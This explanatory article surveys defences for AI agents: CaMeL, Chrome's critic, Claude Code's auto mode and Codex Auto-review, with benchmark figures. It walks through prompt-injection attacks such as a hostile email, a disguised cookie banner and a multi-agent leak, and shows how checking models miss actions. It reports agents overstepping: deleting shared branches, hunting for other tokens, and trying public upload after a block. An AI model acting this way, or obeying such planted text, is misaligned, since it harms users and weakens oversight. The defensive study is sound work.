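An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It calls the tools and stores their results without showing them to the privileged model. The program calls the quarantined model as a function that takes text and must return a value of the required type, here an email address.

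The interpreter also attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The label carries over to anything computed from that value. Because the quarantined model found `address` in `email`, the interpreter treats `address` as coming from the same untrusted source as `email`.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns a decision with a reason. The policy is the decision point, and the interpreter is the enforcement point. One policy might allow the agent to send email only to a trusted recipient. Another might prevent it from sending a private document to anyone who isn't a permitted reader.

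### A request that meets a hostile email

Suppose an attacker wrote the last email the user received and hid two instructions in it, one to forward the whole inbox to `mallory@example.net` and one to give that address as Bob's.

| Step | What CaMeL does | What the hostile text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The privileged model writes the program from the user's request | Nothing, because the model has not seen the email |
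| Fetching | The interpreter stores the email and labels its source as untrusted | Nothing |
| Extraction | The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address | The address may be Mallory's, but the model has no tool for forwarding the inbox |
| Policy check | The policy for `send_email` examines the address and its label | Nothing, because the label shows an untrusted source whatever the address is |
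| Approval | The interpreter refuses to send the reminder or asks the user | A careless user may approve the wrong address |

If the user approves, Mallory receives a reminder about a meeting. The rest of the inbox is safe because no line of the program forwards it.

However, the policy cannot distinguish a false address from a true one. If Bob had written the email and given his real address, the address would still be labeled as coming from an untrusted source, and the user would get the same question unless Bob was already a trusted contact. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens users, who may start approving everything out of fatigue. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

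### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals across office, banking, travel and chat settings. The attacker plants instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. Pairing each task with the attacker goals in its setting gives 949 combinations in recent versions. The benchmark records how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

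Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers confirm that very few attacks succeed, but they also show that agents using CaMeL complete far fewer tasks. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL cut successful attacks from 28.3% to 0.4% with its policies on. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which also compares CaMeL with a rival system, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of the 97 tasks.

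Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of CaMeL's policies from that of having two models. They ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times, with the policies off and then on. Some of the runs with attacks did not finish, so the table includes only completed runs.

| | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attack, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
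| Tasks completed without attack, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

The policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped only a handful of attacks, but AgentDojo likely understates their value because most of its attacks are easy for this design to stop without them. Garby and colleagues estimate that 97 of the 144 banking combinations need a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so separating the models is generally enough to defeat them. In the other 47, the plan already contains a call that the attacker could misuse. An attacker who knew that the target used CaMeL would concentrate on cases like these, where the policies matter most.

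A low attack rate can also result from an agent doing very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and counted 5,581 runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two working tool calls before stopping. Some of these task failures may come from how the researchers set up CaMeL. The privileged model writes code to handle results it will never see, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns, and AgentDojo does not supply one by default.

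The benefit also depends on the model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran the 949 attacks on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues advise against concluding from the zero that companies using the strongest models no longer need CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. In a large public competition where people adapted their attacks to the target, some succeeded against every leading model tested.

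CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence.

### What an attacker can still do

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity: the agent can follow only a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. Outside data may influence which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one, however persuasive the hostile text is. A checking model gives no such assurance, because it misses some attacks and an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

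The guarantee depends on the plan that the privileged model writes. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' runs with the policies off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The program would carry out whatever instructions the file contained, so whoever wrote the file could control the agent even though the privileged model never read it. An attack succeeded this way once with each model.

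False data can also make an agent take the wrong branch of a sensible plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The researchers adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Plans for such agents often include a step to close any cookie banner, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one. The quarantined model identified it as a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped a simple version of the attack but not one built with more flexible advertising code.

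Labels can miss information that leaks through a branch. If a plan sends a message only when a bank balance is above a set amount, the recipient learns something about the balance, even if the message doesn't mention it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, shows that labels based only on data flow are not enough for some plans. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels actions inside a branch.

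Garby and colleagues found a leak that even labels on branches can miss. Suppose a program starts with two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, both set to true. It sets `tmp` to false if the balance is high, then sets `rich` to false if `tmp` is still true, so `rich` ends up true only if the balance is high. But when the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes `rich`, and CaMeL labels a variable only when a line that changes it runs. The interpreter therefore treats `rich` as public and lets the program send an email that depends on it. An attacker cannot write this program, because the privileged model takes no instructions from outside text, so the leak occurs only if the model writes such code itself. The example still shows that CaMeL lacks a proof that its labels catch every leak.

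Systems with several agents have a more practical weakness. In a test with GPT-5.2, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarising the job applicants. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and summarised it. The database also contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. Neither agent's privileged model saw that instruction. But the coordinating agent's program put the summary into its message to a notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as a request from its user and added an email to the attacker to its plan.

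The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

An agent using CaMeL can copy the action items in an email to a to-do list, because the items are only data. It cannot simply carry them out, because the email would then determine which tools the agent calls. The privileged model has to anticipate everything that might turn up. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks came from committing to a plan too early. In some, a tool's result made an extra step necessary. In others, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned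 data for different dates, and the program that received it continued unchanged.

Stronger models write better plans. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

Computer use is harder because the screen can change in many ways. The plans that Foerster and colleagues' system wrote averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that the agent never used. The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The 57% is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, of which the agent completed 62 with it in at least one of five attempts. It completed only 31 on the first attempt, and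 an agent that spends money or sends messages can't usually count on more attempts.

Microsoft's Fides avoids a fixed plan by calling the privileged model again after each step while hiding what the tools returned. Foerster and colleagues found that Fides completed about as many computer tasks as CaMeL, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

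Some tasks fail because a policy blocks data that the agent legitimately needs. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount and the payee have to come from the file. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose privileged model can mark such a value as acceptable when it writes the plan, before the agent has read any outside data. With its policies always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL did with policies. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models.

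In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to make the payment requested in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent was doing what the user asked. A rule against using any data from the file would have blocked the legitimate payment as well as the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues encountered the same case in their own tests and did not count it among the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

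One advantage of fixing a plan in advance is that software can inspect it before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues use CaMeLoT to inspect CaMeL's program in this way. In their example, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL itself would check the rule only when the agent tried to do so, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite-state machine and looks for any route to the disconnection without an approval. If it finds one, it sends the route back to the privileged model, which can add the missing step. The method may reject some safe plans because it treats a loop as if it could run any number of times.

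### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

An agent in Chrome has to read web pages to know where to click, often while the user is logged in to other sites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes protections inspired partly by the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL. Chrome isolates a different model than those designs do, a checking model called the User Alignment Critic. Chrome's planning model, a version of Google's Gemini, reads web pages and may therefore obey an instruction hidden in one.

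The critic reviews each action the planning model proposes. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If it vetoes the action, it sends the reason to the planning model, which can then try something else. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user. Anthropic also withholds tool results from the model that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

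Suppose a user asks the agent to put a T-shirt in a shopping cart, and a customer review on the shop's page contains a hidden instruction to change the delivery address. If the planning model follows that instruction, the critic should flag the address change as unrelated to the request. But if the page misstates the price, adding the shirt to the cart still appears to match the request, and the critic doesn't see the page, which might reveal the error.

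Chrome's agent can respond to what it finds on a page, so it avoids many of the failures that a fixed plan causes. But it gives up CaMeL's guarantee that an action missing from the program cannot happen. Chrome's planning model can propose any action, and the critic has to recognise the bad ones. Parker writes that web content cannot poison the critic "directly". It may still do so indirectly, because the critic reviews actions written by a planning model that may already be following an attacker's instructions.

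### Limits on sites, and confirmations

Browsers stop the code on one website from reading another website's data. They identify each site by its origin, roughly its web address without the page name. An agent can bypass this protection without breaking any browser rule because, as *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) explains, data from one page may stay in the agent's history when it moves to another.

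Chrome therefore limits the origins an agent can use in each task. The agent can only read from origins on one list, but can also click and type on those on another. When the planning model proposes visiting a new origin, a variant of the critic first decides whether it is relevant to the task. Buying a T-shirt does not require the user's webmail, so an instruction to copy emails from there should fail. The limit gives less protection when a task involves both sites, such as finding a discount code in an email and using it in the shop, because the agent may then read from one and type into the other.

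A web address can also carry stolen data, for example in the text after the site's name. To prevent this, Chrome applies an exact rule that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

Parker wrote that Chrome had started with a simpler version that tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act. In *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026), Berschadski again described limiting agents to relevant origins but did not say whether Chrome had added the separate read-only list.

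The final safeguard is the user, whom Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services. Chrome also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model cannot access directly. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or have the user take the last step. Chrome uses both exact rules and models to decide when to ask, so it may miss some consequential actions. Willison warned in 2023 that people who are asked too often learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

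Google has published much less evidence for Chrome's protections than researchers have for CaMeL. Parker describes automated tests that attack the agent on malicious websites, and says engineers use the attacks' success rate to judge each change. But neither Parker nor Berschadski reports that rate, how often the critic vetoes harmless actions, or how often Chrome interrupts users.

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, measured a weakness affecting the origin limits. Chrome hides embedded frames, such as advertisements, if their origin has nothing to do with the task. However, a shop's page may also run an advertising company's script, which can write text straight into the page. The browser then attributes that text to the shop. On 1,270 real web pages, this standard method wrongly attributed to the site itself 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed.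 An instruction in such an element would pass Chrome's check on frames.

Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, records which script wrote each element and shows the model one element at a time. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past its planning model, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner (not Chrome's). The attacks that got past INTACT's model still needed the user's consent. Showing the elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

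## Claude Code's auto mode: a second model that approves or blocks each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks shell commands and other risky actions in place of the user. This model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is similar to Chrome's critic. Anthropic has published several error rates for it, and outside researchers have also tested it.

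Anthropic announced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who have approved a long series of harmless commands stop reading them. The approval rate alone does not prove fatigue, since most of the commands probably deserved approval. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for single actions while rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented to them.

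Many users had also found ways to avoid the requests. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A sandbox is a safer way to reduce interruptions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that one cut requests by 84%. However, somebody has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needs network access weakens the isolation.

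Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch overeager agents, which understand the task but go further than the user would approve, and honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges what an action will affect. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In an example that resembles the PocketOS case, an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for another token.

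### Three tiers of action

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers, so that the checking model reviews only those that could do real damage.

| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading files, searching text and anything a narrow rule of the user's allows | None by the model |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | None by the model, because the user can inspect and reverse the edits with version control |
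| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents and changes to files elsewhere | The checking model approves or blocks the action |

Auto mode suspends a user's broadest rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the third tier. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests. Even a narrow rule may allow a command with a harmful argument that the rule's author didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the checking model.

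A company can also write exact rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval. Software applies these rules before the checking model runs, and the model cannot override them. Like other rules that match text, they can miss the same action written another way. For example, a rule about commands beginning with `git push` does not match `git -C <folder> push`, which also uploads code.

### A fast filter, then reasoning

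The checking model works in two stages. In the first, it outputs yes or no as a single token and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the model flags an action, it runs again on the same input, with the final instruction replaced by one to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage can therefore reuse most of the processing from the first.

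Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", and the agent proposes a command that deletes every matching branch on the shared server. The first stage should flag the deletion. In the second stage, the model should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

As in Ge's test with two models, the second stage can only release actions that the fast first stage has flagged, so any dangerous action the first stage misses runs without further review.

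Each review adds a round trip and uses tokens. Since August, Anthropic has not charged users on its individual and Team plans for those tokens.

### What the checking model does not receive

The checking model receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which contains standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code withholds the agent's messages and tool results.

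Claude Code withholds the agent's messages from the checking model so that they cannot influence its decision. An overeager agent might write that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion, and the checking model might accept the claim if it read it. Claude Code also withholds tool results, to keep hostile text away from the checking model, as in CaMeL and Chrome. If such text leads the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the checking model can still judge that the user never asked for this.

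Anthropic compared this choice with two others. When the checking model also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the second model often cannot determine where a value came from. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the agent may have found the ID in a list or made it up. The volume ID in the PocketOS request would have posed the same problem.

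Anthropic has since used ordinary software to restore some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and gives the result to the checking model. The model's input also includes whether the destination of an upload is public or private. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain hostile instructions.

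Delegation creates another gap because a subagent receives its task as if it came from a user. A checking model that looked only at the subagent's session would therefore treat the task as authorised. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar confusion between agents in CaMeL. To address this, Claude Code has the checking model review a task before the main agent delegates it, when the user's original request is still available. The model also reviews the subagent's work at the end, but it can then only attach a warning to the report.

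### Block rules and the user's consent

The original version had more than twenty block rules in four groups, which covered destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing reviews that protect other people. The current list is much longer and includes deploying to production, switching off the tests that guard security features, and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history.

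The rules are English sentences, and a company can add its own. It can also list the code repositories, storage and internal websites it trusts. The checking model ranks rules in four levels.

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hard deny | Blocks the action even if the user asks for it |
| Soft deny | Blocks the action unless an exception or an explicit request applies |
| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft deny |
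| Explicit user intent | Overrides any remaining soft deny |

The last level requires a specific request, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force push but "clean up the repo" does not. A model applies all four levels, so even a hard deny depends on its judgement. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells companies to use exact rules, which software checks before the model does.

A company that configures its own list of soft-deny rules but omits the entry `"$defaults"` loses every built-in rule in that list. A single developer can also add an exception that overrides a soft-deny rule set by the organisation.

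The checking model also considers prohibitions that a user states in conversation. If Jason Lemkin had announced his code freeze in auto mode, the model should have treated it as a reason to block changes, at least those that reached the third tier. But the model rereads the conversation at each check instead of storing the prohibition as a rule, so it may miss the freeze if Claude Code removes that message when shortening a long conversation to save space.

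### What happens after a refusal

When auto mode blocks an action, the tool call returns a reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. This makes false positives less disruptive, since the agent can usually continue by another route. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

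If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The limits guard against an agent that keeps trying different ways to reach the same harmful result. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Some runs, such as scheduled jobs, have no user to ask. At first, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, so the agent can go on trying. Claude Code also refuses an action if the checking model returns no usable verdict, so the system is fail-closed in that respect.

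### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested each stage on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the results.

| Error rate | After the fast filter | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
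| False positives, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives, 52 overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negatives, 1,000 synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The fast filter alone would block about 850 out of 10,000 harmless calls. The reasoning stage releases about 810 of them, leaving 40 blocked. But it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, so both false negative rates rise.

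To see the full tradeoff, suppose that 100 of 10,000 calls are dangerous (the proportion Ge used) and that the rates for overeager actions apply to all of them.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls let through | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless calls blocked | 842 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 10% | 68% |

The second stage lets through about ten more dangerous calls and avoids 800 false alarms. In ordinary work, dangerous calls are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. If only 10 in 10,000 calls were dangerous, auto mode would block about eight of them and let two through. It would also block 40 harmless calls, so about one block in six would be correct.

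The 17% is very uncertain because it corresponds to only nine misses out of 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% does not match any whole number of cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs. The rate for synthetic leaks is more precise, at about 4% to 7%, but these leaks may be easier to recognise than a real agent's mistakes.

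The 52 cases could also make auto mode look better than it is. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and Anthropic used the same set to tune the first stage.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) as consent to a force push. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

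### Two harder tests by outside researchers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The user's goal was clear in each, but the exact target, the extent of the action or its risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous actions that resulted.

Part of the reason was the second tier. The checking model never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions that changed something, because they were edits to files in the project. When a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing the file where the tool stored its data. The checking model also did badly on the 160 actions it did review, with a false negative rate of 70.3% and a false positive rate of 31.9%. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because ordinary work contains fewer ambiguous requests. But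 vague requests are common enough that a user should name the target of any deletion.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines commands whose text does not reveal what they do. The command `make clean` runs whatever steps the project's Makefile lists under "clean". Those steps may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A model that receives only the command cannot tell which it will delete.

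The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run also destroyed a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. They then replaced auto mode's check with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox without network access and gives a checking model a report of the effects. If the model objects, Caper restores the earlier state. The harm rate fell to 6.9% with the same agent and checking model. On 682 tasks from another benchmark, SABER, the rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

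Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the checking model and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so these figures do not measure Anthropic's own checking model. A better model might be stricter, but strictness alone would not solve the problem. When the researchers gave their checking model the full conversation and no report of effects, it blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that used identical commands. With the report, it blocked 1.0%. Decisions with the report took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it, and the sandbox added half a second for each approved command.

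### Auto mode compared with people

Before making auto mode the default in August, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

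People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Both therefore missed the other 110, so adding a person who clicks through requests would have improved very little on auto mode alone.

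The experiment is good evidence that habitual approval gives weak protection, but weaker evidence about careful review. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not have harmed anything they owned. Someone responsible for a live database would have more reason to read each request. Anthropic also gives no false positive rate for this experiment, which matters because a system that blocked every action would have scored 100%.

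A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These users did have something to lose, but they chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. The percentages would also make auto mode look safer than it was if the pipeline flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than with manual approval.

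Among companies on Team and Enterprise plans that had adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may have caused some of the increase by letting tasks run without interruption, but developers who already produced more code may also have been the first to choose it.

Anthropic strengthened the checking model in response to red-teaming by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The model's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo also tested the strengthened version on separate attacks that Anthropic never had access to, and auto mode improved on those too. These results don't come from the 52 cases used in March, so they don't show whether the 17% figure has changed.

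Anthropic defends its choice of baseline by arguing that most users already approve requests out of habit. In March, it conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and asked for more independent evidence, particularly on prompt injection.

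### Prompt injection and Codex's Auto-review

Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection that included Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. OpenAI had released it in April for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex runs most actions in a sandbox without review. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, such as reaching the network, a separate agent approves or refuses it.

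In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

On synthetic tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that aimed to run outside code or leak data. Anthropic's 17% comes from real actions by a different agent, so comparing it with the 9.7% does not show which reviewer is better. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer considers only actions that cross the sandbox boundary. Claude Code similarly does not review edits inside the project.

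For the commissioned test, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. It had developed the attacks against an older Claude model that was not in the test. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent | With the checking model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

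The zero is weak evidence of how well auto mode itself works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and Codex with Auto-review let through less than a third as many as Codex with full access. Both agents used the same browser tools, so the test left out protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

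The 720 attempts, none of which succeeded, were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If all the runs were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. If the runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the evidence would amount to only 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%. An attacker can also study auto mode and design a new attack for it. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time.

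A check on intent can also fail when an attacker deceives the user. In an internal exercise in February, before auto mode's release, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the action matched the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocked network destinations and files it cannot open, would have prevented the harm.

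### Whether the two models make the same mistakes

Anthropic developed both the agent in Claude Code and its default checking model. If the two learned similar tendencies in training, the checking model may approve a bad action for the same reason that the agent proposed it. This may have happened in the March misses, when both models read "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, but another developer's model might have read the phrase the same way.

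Evidence from other tasks shows that language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

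Using models from different companies helped only a little. With differences in accuracy and some other features accounted for, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even across companies. Kim and colleagues also used models as judges and found that the judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

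Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from approving shell commands, but studies of judging suggest a similar conclusion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of automated judge from another company. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that adding judges helps less than one would expect from their number. It proposes detecting shared errors by looking for contradictions common to several models, but this misses errors that the models make consistently.

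Codex, like Claude Code, uses a reviewer from the same model family as the agent. Vaughan (2026) cites data from GitHub pull requests suggesting that an AI reviewer writes fewer comments on code from the same product. Fewer comments need not mean more missed faults, and reviewing finished code is a different task from approving an action.

Shared errors also affect how to read auto mode's own figures. Claude chose the 52 overeager actions itself, so the 17% miss rate already includes any blind spot the two models share. The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers came from the study's designers, and the 1,000 leaks were synthetic. Such tests can leave out cases where the agent and the checking model make the same mistake, which may partly explain their lower miss rates.

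A direct test would give checking models from several developers the same real actions that Claude proposed and compare which ones each model missed. Such a test is technically possible, since Wu and colleagues have run auto mode with an OpenAI model as the checker.

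## OAuth, MCP and agent accounts: acting for a person with limited permissions

Two models with the same blind spot may both accept a harmful action, but the action still fails if the service that receives it rejects the agent's credentials. An organisation therefore has to decide which credentials its agents get. Suppose an employee, Priya, uses an agent to manage her calendar, and the agent deletes a meeting by mistake. The credentials it logged in with determine how much damage it can do and what record it leaves.

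| What the agent uses | What it can do | What the calendar's log records |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's own login | Everything Priya can do | Priya deleted the meeting |
| A service account, which is an account for software | Everything the account can do, often in every employee's calendar | The service account deleted the meeting, with no sign of who asked |
| Its own identity, with authority delegated by Priya | Only what Priya has delegated | The agent deleted the meeting on Priya's behalf |

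Letting the agent use Priya's login is the easiest option to set up, but an investigator can't separate her actions from the agent's, and the company can't shut the agent out without changing her password. A service account fixes both problems but doesn't show that the agent was acting for Priya. Delegation identifies both Priya and the agent, but the company's login system and every service the agent uses have to support it.

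Few companies seem to treat agents as independent identities. *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and technology by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), cites data from Gravitee, a software vendor, in which only 21.9% of organisations did so, while 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys.

### Access tokens

OAuth lets Priya give the agent access to her calendar without sharing her password. She signs in to an authorisation server, such as her company's login service, and approves a request to read the calendar. The server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The calendar service checks the token before it responds.

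Many tokens are signed lists of fields, so a service can detect any alteration. Three of the fields limit what the agent can do:

- The scope lists the permitted operations, for example `calendar:read`.
- The audience identifies the service that should accept the token.
- The expiry is the time after which the token stops working.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A thief who copies one from a log file can use it until it expires, so a short lifetime limits the damage.

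Ordinary OAuth works well when one program uses one service for one person. But an agent's request often passes through several services, and each of them must identify whose request it is.

### Token exchange

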